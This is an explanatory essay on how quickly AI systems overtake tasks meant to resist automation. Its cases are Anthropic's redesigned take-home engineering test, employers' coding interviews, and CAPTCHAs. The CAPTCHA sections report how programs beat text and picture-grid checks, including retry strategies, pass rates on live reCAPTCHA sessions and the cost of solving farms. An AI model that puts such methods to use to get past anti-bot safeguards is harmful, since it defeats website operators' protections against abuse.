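# How quickly AI overtakes tasks designed to resist automation

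## What it means for a task to resist automation, and to be overtaken

Since early 2024, the AI company Anthropic has asked applicants for one of its engineering jobs to take a timed programming test at home. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how he wrote the test and then had to redesign it twice, because successive versions of Claude, the company's AI model, outperformed most applicants and later matched the best. Website owners, teachers and AI researchers also design tasks they expect machines to fail. How long do such tasks resist automation, and can past designs be used to forecast how long the next one will?

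A task is automation-resistant if its designers intended current machines to fail it and suitable people to succeed, and said so. This excludes unsolved problems in mathematics, which people also fail, and chores that machines do badly but nobody set as a test. The designers' statement matters because it amounts to a prediction made on a known date, which later events can prove wrong.

### Models, benchmarks and what lies behind a score

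Most of the machines in question are large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models that learn from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as writing, translating or summarising. Many can now also read images, write computer code and operate other software. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) notes that companies also quote benchmark scores in press releases and regulatory filings.

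A model's score always depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. A harness may let the model run the code it has just written, read the error message and try again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, always tests the model and the harness together. Changing the harness can change the score a lot. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks called SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports that a single model's scores on another set of tasks differed by 20 percentage points or more between harnesses, which is about the difference between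 one generation of models and the next.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a problem. With more of it, a model can write out more intermediate steps, check them and start again. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from test-time compute and the later stages of training, whereas earlier ones came mostly from making models bigger. A model may therefore pass a test using more computation than any ordinary user would pay for, or fail it only because the testers stopped it too early.

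Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates the problem with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. Rewording the questions does not remove the problem. The paper cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the level of GPT-4. Keeping the questions secret gives only partial protection. A model that has never seen a secret medical question may still have read the published case report it was based on, and a new word problem may follow a template that the model has seen thousands of times. The paper also counts answers that a model finds during the test itself, such as on the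 web. That is better treated as a fault in how the testers ran the test, since it can happen with a model whose training data were clean. In both cases, the model appears to pass earlier than its ability warrants.

### Three purposes, three kinds of loss

Some resistant tasks are designed to tell people from programs. A familiar example is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted letters or small photographs that a website shows before it lets a visitor in. It has to admit nearly every human visitor, including the tired and the hurried, so its designers cannot make it much harder without turning people away. Once programs do as well as ordinary visitors, it no longer keeps programs out. A CAPTCHA can fail well before that, because a program can try again. Anthropic recommends separating the chance of at least one success in several attempts from the chance that every attempt succeeds, and only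 the first matters for a CAPTCHA. A program that solves 30% of the puzzles has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts.

Hiring tests and university assignments serve to tell able people from less able people who may use AI. The harm comes when candidates submit a machine's answers as their own, so that their scores no longer reflect their ability; employers don't object to the machine being able to do the test. This happens gradually. Once a model does as well as the average candidate, everyone below that level gains by letting it do the work, and their scores bunch together while the strongest candidates still stand out. Hume's test went through this phase before a later model reached the top of the scale. Other employers have had less warning. In Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, an engineer at the software company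 recalls writing a new take-home challenge, after which Claude Opus 4.5 came out and solved it more or less on the first attempt. When a test fails in this way, the employer loses a quick way to choose whom to interview, and interviews take up a lot of staff time.

Researchers who want to measure AI progress, by contrast, expect models to pass eventually and learn something when they do. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the AI research organisation Epoch AI, argues on its podcast that even a benchmark on which models score 100% on the day of release is useful, because it puts a number on what had been an impression. Once models pass, however, researchers have to pay for a replacement. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise because models solve the easy questions first, leaving only questions near the limit of the models' ability to tell them apart, and few experts can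 write those. The steep rise in their formal model follows from an assumption about how scarce such experts are, so the model is weak evidence for it, but Epoch AI's benchmark builders describe the same tendency in their own work.

A lag of one year is therefore a failure for a CAPTCHA that a site meant to rely on indefinitely, but respectable for a benchmark, if the host of the Epoch AI podcast is right that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two.

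### Choosing the two dates

A task is overtaken when a publicly reported AI system has reached the stated human reference score, or 90% if none exists, under the task's own conditions. The lag is the time from the task's first use or publication to the date AI overtook it. Both dates can be chosen in more than one way, and the choice can change the lag by years.

The measured lag between a test's start and its being overtaken depends on which date counts as the start. Hume began work on his test after November 2023, applicants were taking it from early 2024, and Anthropic released it to the public only after Claude Opus 4.5 had matched the best of them. Its lag under the original time limit would therefore be negative if counted from publication. First use is the sensible start for a test that employers or websites use privately, and publication is the sensible start for one that researchers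 announce publicly. There is also a case for using the design date, because designers judge difficulty against the models they know at the time. MirrorCode, a benchmark built by Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Tom Adamczewski, its main developer, says that models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Those tasks lasted no time if measured from publication, but they did resist models for part of the period in which he was building the benchmark. However, few designers record the design date.

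When the lag ends depends on which people the model is compared with. A human baseline is the measured score of a described group of people, and the description deserves as much attention as the score. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological knowledge, evaluators should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and where their test conditions differed from the model's.

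An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the average person scores 60% on a new test, experts score 90%, and the best person found so far scores 98%. The best available models then improve as follows.

| Months after publication | Best model's score | Human score newly reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | none |
| 10 | 62% | average person (60%) |
| 16 | 74% | none |
| 25 | 83% | none |
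| 34 | 91% | experts (90%) |
| 40 | 93% | none; best person (98%) still ahead |

In the same series of scores, the lag is 10 months against the average person and 34 months against experts. No model has yet overtaken the best person, so that lag is right-censored, meaning we know only that it is at least 40 months. The time between these dates depends partly on the mix of questions. If the designers included many questions of medium difficulty and few hard ones, a model might go from 60% to 90% in a single release.

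A different harness would also shift the dates. If the model from month 25 had run in a harness that added 9.5 points (the difference between the two SWE-bench Pro results above), it would have scored 92.5%, and the lag against experts would have shrunk from 34 months to 25.

The right human score for comparison depends on the task's purpose. For a CAPTCHA, it is the score of an ordinary visitor. For a hiring test, it is the score of strong applicants, or of the middling applicant if the employer cares about the whole ranking. A benchmark of graduate-level science needs scores from specialists in the field, and a claim that machines surpass all people would need the best person's score. Where nobody has measured people, the fallback is a near-perfect score, set at 90% to leave some room for faulty questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's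 finding that many tasks in a well-known programming benchmark had checks that rejected correct solutions, which means no model can legitimately score 100% on it.

The phrase "under the task's own conditions" covers time limits. At the time of Hume's account, Claude equalled the best human result on his test within the two-hour limit, but people with unlimited time still did better. AI had therefore overtaken the timed test but not the same problem without a time limit. The word "publicly" can make the recorded date weeks or months later than the real one, because companies try their models on tests before release.

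### Overtaken, saturated, automated

A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best models from one another. Saturation depends on how models compare with each other, while being overtaken depends on how they compare with people, and either can happen first. In the invented example, the best model passes the average person in month 10. If the next-best models scored 50% and 41% that month, the test would still rank them clearly, so it would be overtaken but not saturated. If all the leading models were instead stuck within a percentage point of one another at about 35%, the test would be saturated even though people were still far ahead.

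Akhtar and colleagues, who studied 60 text benchmarks, use a stricter definition of saturation. They require the leading models to be statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score the benchmark allows. They call a tie far below that ceiling stagnation, since a new kind of model may break it. In practice they estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, so the index they compute from leaderboards does not cleanly separate saturation from stagnation. By that index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. They deliberately leave human scores out of the definition, on the grounds that such scores are often missing or inconsistently measured. That is reasonable for choosing between models, but without a human comparison their count does not show how many tasks have been overtaken.

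Neither event shows that machines can do the job a task stands for. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the way test results tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Hume's team still hires engineers, but their work has moved towards difficult debugging, designing whole systems and working out how to check that those systems are correct. He finds these hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. This suggests one source of the gap, since test designers have to choose work that fits into a short sitting and can be scored, and models may well be strongest on that kind of work.

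The two Epoch AI researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have predicted far larger economic effects from a model that could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of advanced science questions that web searches alone do not answer. He suspects that turning long, complicated work into a test systematically leaves something out. Burnham replies that success on a benchmark was only ever evidence that a model can do more tasks of the same kind, and that people who expected whole occupations to follow were reading too much into it. On either view, a record of lags can help forecast results on the next test, but a forecast about jobs would need other evidence.

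### The six groups of cases

Anthropic's take-home test is the case its own designer has described in the most detail. CAPTCHAs have been in practical use the longest, and researchers put attention checks into online surveys for the same purpose, to keep programs out. Winograd schemas are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only with everyday knowledge. They belong with later sets of questions from which the designers removed whatever a chosen model could already answer. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver has to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids or, in the latest version, behind an unfamiliar game. Specialists have also written exam questions at the edge of their own fields that were meant to be too hard for the leading models. University coursework differs from the other cases because most of it is older than the AI systems, and teachers have had to make it resistant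 afterwards.

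## Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers

In November 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and was spending considerably more on chips than before. It lacked performance engineers, the programmers who make software run fast on a particular kind of hardware. Hume advertised for applicants on Twitter and got more promising replies than his colleagues had time to follow up with interviews, so he spent two weeks writing a test to pick out the best applicants. He published his account of the test on 21 January 2026, and *Anthropic has to keep revising its technical interview test* (Brandom, 2026) reported on it the next day. The applicants' scores come only from Hume, who works for the company that sells the model, but he also released the original problem, so outsiders can check what models score on it.

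### A slow program on an imaginary chip

Candidates start with a working but slow program and must rewrite it to run faster on a simulated chip. Hume modelled the chip on accelerators, the specialised processors that companies use to train AI. The score is the number of clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock, that the rewritten program needs, so lower is better.

The program moves a batch of items down a branching tree and works out at each branch which way an item goes next. According to Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to the investment firm's public leaderboard for the problem, there are 256 items and 16 rounds of moves. That makes 4,096 moves, so a program that finishes in 1,000 cycles averages about four moves per cycle.

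The starting program does one thing at a time. Candidates can speed it up by using vector operations and packing instructions. Suppose a program must read 80 numbers from memory, add one to each and write them back. At one step per cycle, this takes 240 cycles. A vector operation applies the same instruction to several numbers at once. If it handles eight, the program has ten groups to process and needs 30 cycles. The chip also has separate units for reading, arithmetic and writing, and packing instructions means using them in the same cycle. While one unit writes back the first group, another adds one to each number in the second, and another reads the third. The whole job then takes 12 cycles.

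Packing is hard because an instruction cannot use a result that another unit is still computing. Each item's next step depends on its last one, so a candidate must interleave many items to keep the units busy, without requesting more values than the memory can deliver. The first version of the test also let candidates divide the work among several processor cores, and it contained a bug they had to fix before starting.

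### Why the test might have been expected to last

Hume wanted the test to resemble the job and to give candidates many chances to show their ability, so that the result did not depend on a single insight. He avoided requiring specialist knowledge, so the problem does not involve deep learning, which most performance engineers had not worked on at the time. He also wanted the test to be enjoyable, and he made it deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish. Candidates had four hours at home, enough time to learn an unfamiliar system and build their own debugging tools, which is difficult in a 50-minute interview.

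Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks applicants to do take-home tests without Claude unless the company says otherwise. Anthropic allowed Claude for this test. Hume reasoned that engineers would use AI in the job, and that longer problems are harder for AI to solve completely, so candidates would still need skills of their own.

That reasoning holds only while the test is longer than the models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete. Even then, the test's length protects it less than it seems to. The test ranked candidates by cycle count and didn't require a complete solution, so a model only had to get further in four hours than they did.

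### Version 1: early 2024 to May 2025

The test worked well at first. One applicant scored far above the rest, joined the company in early February 2024 and soon worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Hume says their scores gave him the confidence to hire them. But these examples cover only people who passed. Hume gives no figures for how well the scores predicted performance, and the company never saw how rejected applicants would have done.

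About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better to hand the whole task to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a faster program than almost anyone had written in four hours. He replaced the test then, while the strongest applicants still stood out.

Hume had already seen Claude models beat another of his questions. In 2023, Anthropic's live interviews relied on common programming tasks that early Claude models knew well enough to solve easily. Hume wrote a question based on an obscure problem from his own work, which called for problem-solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus beat the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. Both models came out in the first half of 2024, so each part probably lasted between a few months and a year and a half.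 The team still uses the question because its other live questions aren't resistant to AI either. This matters less in a live interview than in a take-home test, since the interviewer can watch the candidate work.

### Version 2: mid-2025 to November 2025

Version 1 was easy to repair because it contained far more than anyone could explore in four hours. Hume used Claude Opus 4 to find the point where the model began to struggle, and made that the new starting point. He tidied the starter code, added features to the chip and removed the multiple cores, since Claude had already solved that part. The new version depended more on clever ideas for speeding up the program and less on debugging or writing a lot of code. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two, because candidates had trouble finding four free hours and this was delaying applications by weeks.

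The shorter limit probably favoured the model. Hume observes that Claude works fast, while people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem before they start improving the program. That leaves them one hour to improve it, compared with three under the old limit.

Version 2 lasted several months. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Hume watched a test version work on the problem for two hours. It reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly treated memory speed as a hard limit, as most people do at that point. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick for getting around the limit. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best result any person had achieved in that time.

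The hint makes that session a poor test of what the model could do alone. Hume therefore repeated the test in a harness that Anthropic uses to give models large amounts of test-time compute, where Opus 4.5 beat the best human result within two hours. He doesn't say whether those runs included a hint.

The person who set the human result had used Claude 4 heavily. Comparing a model working alone with an engineer using AI is right for a test that permits AI, because an employer wants to know what the engineer adds to the model. Version 2 could no longer measure that once a newer model alone did as well as the test's best candidate working with an older one.

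### What longer runs achieved

Along with the released problem, Hume published the cycle counts that Claude models had reached. The problem uses version 2's instructions and single core, so these counts can be compared with version 2 scores.

| Cycles | Model | Time and set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | many hours in the harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | casual Claude Code session; about equal to the best human result in two hours |
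| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than two hours of test-time compute |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness |

Even with many hours, Claude Opus 4 could not match the best person's two-hour result, which helps explain why version 2 worked at first. For Opus 4.5, the choice of harness mattered more than the extra hours. The two-hour harness run used 211 fewer cycles than the Claude Code session, and another nine and a half hours saved only 92 more.

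Hume gives no cycle count for the fastest human solution without a time limit, but says it was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even in its longest runs. His account suggests that this is because people benefited more from extra time. Claude gained less and less from additional hours. On version 1, the strongest of the people who ignored the deadline had written small compilers, programs that work out efficient instructions automatically, and had found optimisations he had not anticipated. A compiler probably takes hours to write before it saves any cycles, so a two-hour limit rules out some of the best work that people can do.

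Later results cast doubt on that human advantage. Paradigm lists a run in which Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, reached 999 cycles in four hours from a single request. That is 27% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5's best result, and the run fit within the time limit that version 1 gave candidates. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 cycles in three hours. GLM 5.2, a non-Anthropic model, reached 1,990 in three hours and 1,404 after 48 hours of repeated attempts.

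Paradigm describes these runs as single data points that may not be reproducible, and the leaderboard has no connection with Anthropic. The problem has also been public since January 2026, so newer models may have learned from existing solutions. Even so, a person would now need a program that runs in fewer than 999 cycles to beat the best listed model run. Hume was comparing people with a model whose best was 1,363 cycles, and "substantially" is too vague to establish whether the human record was below 999.

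Scores that people have submitted to the leaderboard cannot easily settle the question. Each is tied to an X account, and Paradigm's listed rules do not prohibit using AI, so a model may have written some or all of a program entered under a person's name. Hume's claim is good evidence about January 2026, but extending it to Claude Fable 5 would require a documented human score below 999.

### Ban AI, raise the bar or change the task

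Once Anthropic released Opus 4.5, candidates' best strategy on version 2 would be to let the model do the work. Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test, but Hume doubted that the company could enforce this. He also felt that, since people still played a vital part in the team's work alongside Claude, he ought to be able to design a test that let them show what they could contribute.

Others suggested passing only candidates who did substantially better than Claude Code alone. Hume expected Claude to improve the program while candidates were still reading the problem. They would understand its changes only afterward, so their best strategy might be to watch Claude work.

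The remaining option was to design a new task, but Opus 4.5 might solve that too, or no person might be able to do it in two hours. Hume began with one of the trickier optimisations from his own work, swapping the rows and columns of a table of data inside the chip. The chip's memory is divided into banks, and simultaneous requests to the same bank are handled one at a time, so the program must spread requests across the banks. With Claude's help, he had a simplified version running in less than a day.

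Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty in a way Hume had not thought of, by reorganising the whole calculation so that it no longer needed to rearrange the data. He changed the task to rule this out, and the model then failed to find the most efficient solution. He still had doubts, so he tried again with a setting that gives Claude more test-time compute, and it solved the problem.

No applicant saw that test, so its lag was zero. Without the last check, Hume might have adopted a test that candidates could beat by changing one setting. He blames his choice of problem. Engineers have struggled with the same difficulty on many kinds of hardware, so the model had plenty of relevant training data.

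### The puzzle version

He therefore looked for a task with few precedents and found a model in Zachtronics puzzle games, in which players program deliberately limited machines. In one of these games, each chip holds only about ten instructions and can store one or two values, so a player may have to use the program's current line to record what has happened so far.

Hume wrote puzzles with a similarly small set of instructions and scored them by how few instructions a solution used. He supplied no debugging tools because the test includes deciding how much effort to put into building them. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it. He then wrote more and had colleagues confirm that people less familiar with the puzzles than he was could still outperform the model.

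Hume says that early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues had outscored every candidate so far. He thinks several separate puzzles may leave less to chance than one long problem. He gives no figures and doesn't say how much test-time compute Opus 4.5 had when it failed. The second omission is important given what happened with the previous task.

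Making the test more novel made it less realistic. The first test gave applicants a sample of the work, while the puzzles resemble it much less. Hume is sad about the change but concludes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The change also makes the company more dependent on evidence that scores predict performance, because the test no longer obviously resembles the job.

At the end of October 2026, Tom's Hardware still described the puzzle version as one that Opus 4.5, by then nearly a year old, had failed. That failure is weak evidence of how Claude Fable 5 would do, because Fable 5 has needed far fewer cycles than Opus 4.5 on the older problem.

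Hume's dates are approximate, but they give the following lags. The answer for version 1 depends on which applicants the model has to beat.

| Test | First used | Human comparison | Model caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | early 2024 | typical applicant | by May 2025 | at most about 16 months |
| Version 1 | early 2024 | almost all applicants | May 2025 | about 16 months |
| Version 1 | early 2024 | strongest applicants | not before its replacement | more than 16 months |
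| Version 2 | May 2025 or later | best applicant in two hours | by November 2025 | at most about six months |
| Data rearrangement | never | none measured | before use | none |
| Puzzles | by January 2026 | colleagues and applicants | not by 21 January 2026 | right-censored after two months at most |

The lag shrank quickly between the first two versions, which could be due to faster progress in AI, to where each version's difficulty was set, or to both. Version 1 seems to have been far too hard for the models of early 2024. Hume started version 2 at the exact point where Claude Opus 4 struggled, so a moderately better model could make rapid progress on it. The engineer at Elicit whose own new test was beaten by Opus 4.5 calls this a treadmill, and argues that employers who set the difficulty just beyond current models will have to keep redesigning their tests. Elicit prefers interviews that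 depend on prioritization, taste and communication. Such interviews may stay useful for longer, but they are much harder to score fairly than a cycle count.

### Coding interviews at other employers

Standard coding interviews use shorter and more familiar problems than Hume's test, and models could solve some of them much earlier. In February 2023, according to *Un responsable technique d'Anthropic déclare que l'entretien de programmation est mort*, Google gave ChatGPT its coding interview questions and concluded that it would have qualified for a level-three engineering job. Two years later, Roy Lee, a student at Columbia University, published a recording of an Amazon interview in which he used an AI tool he had built. Elicit has met candidates who used AI to answer screening questions during calls.

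Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, announced on 27 October 2026 that he had stopped giving coding interviews, Infobae reported. TechRadar's *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* quotes his explanation that a small exercise in React, a tool for building websites, is now as pointless as a quiz on assembly language, because "Claude is now better at both". He once found such exercises a weak but useful guide to who would succeed, but he says the best builders now succeed however they perform on them.

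Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement. He looks through CVs and portfolios for small prototypes that show "taste, empathy, and principled thinking". A prototype reveals what a candidate chose to build, but if Claude wrote the code, a manager has trouble telling how much the candidate contributed, just as with a take-home test.

His decision applies only to his own team. Tom's Hardware points out that applicants for other jobs at Anthropic will probably still have a coding interview. The company continues to ban AI from live interviews unless it says otherwise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*.

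Nicole Bachaud, a labour economist at the jobs site ZipRecruiter, told The Register that she saw no general move away from skills assessments, at least not yet. In an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers, 62.5% of those in the information sector, which includes technology companies, required a formal skills test with the first application, according to figures from Bachaud reported by Infobae. Tom's Hardware reports that about 70% had moved their tests to supervised or in-person sessions to limit the use of AI, but it is unclear from the article whether that is a share of all information-sector employers or only of those that test.

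Skills tests are becoming more common outside technology too. Tilo (2026), in *AI now adding to headcount plans, but critical thinking skills lag*, reports ZipRecruiter's finding that 48% of all employers now use them, up from 38% a year earlier. These figures don't measure whether the tests still pick the right people, but they are consistent with the idea that a hiring test can remain useful after a model can pass it, provided the employer can see who is doing the work.

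Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, relies on supervision of this kind. Today Headline's *no AI in interviews and a 2-day project with the team* reports that in 2025 the company allowed no AI beyond autocomplete in its first technical interviews. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said programming without AI was still a good test of skill and intelligence, and that the rule was fairer to excellent programmers who had never used AI tools. Finalists spent two days in the office working with the team on a real project.

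Other employers let candidates use AI and watch how they use it. The design company Canva encourages applicants to use coding assistants in technical interviews, according to the Kannada-language edition of Asianet News. Canva argues that engineers now spend more time reading and analysing code than writing it, and that traditional interviews fail to assess this. The mock-interview platform interviewing.io surveyed 63 engineers who conduct interviews on it. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, which published the results, reported that questions were getting harder, concern about cheating was growing, and more interviews allowed AI.

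Each approach loses an advantage of the take-home test. Supervision makes it much harder for candidates to hand the task to a model, but it takes staff time, which Hume had been trying to save when more people applied than his colleagues could interview. His objection to raising the bar also applies to an interview that permits AI. If the model does nearly all the work, the finished program is little evidence of the candidate's ability, and the interviewer has to judge how well the candidate directed the model and checked its work.

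## CAPTCHAs and attention checks in online surveys

Websites cannot watch every visitor who signs up, so many rely on CAPTCHAs, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formally defined the idea in *CAPTCHA* and explained why sites needed it. Their first example was a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted for their own universities. Each university ended with more than 21,000 votes, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

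### The argument that either outcome is a gain

Nobody can prove that programs will always fail a test that people pass. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that if the human brain is a kind of program, then one program already passes. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. Some ciphers are secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, and cryptographers state that assumption. A CAPTCHA's security would likewise depend on a problem that AI researchers agree they cannot yet solve, such as reading distorted words.

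The definition of a CAPTCHA uses three numbers. At least a fraction α of people must pass with a probability above β, and anyone with a program that passes with a probability above η must be able to use it to solve the AI problem behind the test. For example, with α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, at least 95% of people would pass more than nine times in ten, and a program that passed more than one time in ten would be an advance in AI. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation because either the test works or somebody solves a useful problem.

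This only follows if the test's code is public, with nothing secret except its random choices, because otherwise a program might pass by getting hold of a secret instead of solving the problem. A computer must also be able to produce the puzzles and their answers, even though no computer can solve them. Distorting a known word is easy for a computer, but undoing the distortion was hard at the time. Von Ahn and colleagues also wanted a CAPTCHA based on understanding text, for people who cannot see or hear well, but this was difficult because programs could understand text about as well as they could generate it.

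The researchers who coined the term CAPTCHA did not expect any single CAPTCHA to last. They observed that researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that were precisely stated and publicised, such as chess. Once a CAPTCHA was broken, a site could switch to a new problem, and the break would not undo the protection the site had already had. Encryption has to last longer, since a message may have to stay secret for years.

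A cryptographer can respond to faster factoring by using longer numbers, but the AI problems behind CAPTCHAs have no equivalent setting. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed repetition instead. If people solve 90% of puzzles, a program solves 30%, and the site requires at least four correct answers out of five, people pass 92% of the time and the program 3%. If the program improves to 80%, it passes 74% of the time under the same rule. More puzzles would separate the two again, but in the paper's formula the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between their success rates. When the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 10, the site needs about 36 times as many puzzles, and once the gap has closed, adding more no longer helps.

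### Distorted words

Von Ahn's group, which had introduced the idea of a CAPTCHA in 2000, designed the distorted-word test that Yahoo used to stop programs from opening email accounts in bulk. The 2003 paper reports that by 2002, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed the test about 80% of the time. The paper gives no measured human pass rate, so the threshold for overtaking the test is 90%, which the program did not reach. But a program that can try again needs a pass rate far below 80% to get through, so the test had failed as a barrier within about two years.

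In December 2013, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues at Google reported a much stronger result in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs, and it read more than 90% correctly in a set of tens of millions. It also solved 99.8% of the hardest text puzzles from reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, and at certain settings it equalled or exceeded human operators. reCAPTCHA dates from 2007, so its text puzzles resisted automation for at most about six years.

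Sites could not keep programs out by distorting the words further. Programs had been reading such text almost perfectly for years, and the extra distortion made people less likely to agree on what it said. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) showed each text puzzle to three people. At least two of them typed the same answer for 84% of simple puzzles, but for only 50% of those with lines or shapes over the letters. Ignoring capitalization raises the figures to 93% and 73%.

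In April 2014, reCAPTCHA's product manager, Vinay Shet, wrote in Google's *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter* that "relying on distorted text alone isn't enough", as quoted by Tech Monitor. Google had begun to rely less on distorted text a year earlier. According to Gizmodo, it had made the words easier for people to read and started to take into account how visitors interacted with the page.

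### Picture grids

From 2014, version 2 of reCAPTCHA showed some visitors a grid of pictures and asked them to select those containing, say, a bus or a fire hydrant. Another type of puzzle cut a single photograph into 16 squares. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) recall in *Robot Visions* that a neural network solved 70.78% of these challenges in 2016, taking 19 seconds for each. Sivakorn led the 2016 work.

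Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay, and compared the results with the best bot results they could find in other researchers' papers.

| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
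| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose games | 18–42 | not available | not available | not available |

Bots were more accurate than people on all four types for which Searles and colleagues give both figures, though the bot figures come from separate studies with their own samples of puzzles. The paper's conclusion, that bots can beat people on both speed and accuracy for all these types, is slightly stronger than its figures support. It found no bot result for the Arkose games, and the bot's time on reCAPTCHA's pictures falls inside the human range. Programs overtook people on reCAPTCHA's picture grids between two and nine years after the grids launched, since the 2016 result was below the human 81% and the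 85% result had appeared by 2023.

*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) made a better-known claim, that its program solved 100% of the CAPTCHAs. The program's best guess about a picture was right 82.4% of the time, but it always got through eventually because reCAPTCHA gives a visitor who makes mistakes further challenges. It needed 2.7 challenges on average, while the one person it was compared with needed 3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tests ran on Google's demonstration page, with 50 to 100 runs per set-up.

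Sivakorn and Gottlieb's result of September 2026 is more worrying for websites, although the percentage is lower. Their program passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions using free models on an ordinary laptop. In separate tests, those models solved only 58% of one type of grid and 43.5% of the other. A program can therefore score well below the human 81% on single puzzles and still pass almost every session. Three independent attempts at 58% would give a 93% chance of at least one success.

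A CAPTCHA that can be beaten may still deter large-scale abuse if passing it costs money. Sites have kept using CAPTCHAs even though spammers have long been able to pay "CAPTCHA farms", where low-paid workers solve the puzzles. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a system from 2025 that solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 types at $0.024 per challenge, or about four cents per success. That is negligible for someone who wants one concert ticket, but a million fake accounts would cost roughly $40,000, though free models remove most of that expense.

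### How far the 2003 argument held

Von Ahn and colleagues were right that the problems were useful and that researchers would solve them. Mori and Malik fit the argument best, because they took up Yahoo's test as a challenge and claimed progress in text recognition generally. In the later cases, the AI advance mostly came first, and breaking the CAPTCHA was a by-product. Google built a network to help put addresses on maps, and it turned out to read CAPTCHAs too. Plesner and colleagues adapted image software that was already public.

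CAPTCHAs may have produced training data for image recognition, the skill they relied on machines lacking. When people pick out the traffic lights in a CAPTCHA, they label images, and Plesner and colleagues mention the suspicion that Google used such labels to train self-driving cars.

The win-win argument does not cover CAPTCHA-solving farms. When a spammer pays a person to solve the puzzle, the site loses its protection without any advance in AI. A CAPTCHA, as defined in 2003, separates people from programs, but site operators often want to know whether a visitor intends to abuse the site. The argument also weighs a benefit to researchers against spam that the website has to deal with.

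### From the puzzle to the visitor

Google's longer-term response was to assess visitors as well as their puzzle answers. In version 2 of reCAPTCHA, people with a trusted browsing record only have to tick a box, while others get a picture puzzle. Version 3 normally shows no puzzle. It scores each visit from 0.0 (probably a bot) to 1.0 (probably a person), based on the visitor's behaviour on the page, the browser and the browser's history, and the site's owner sets the passing score.

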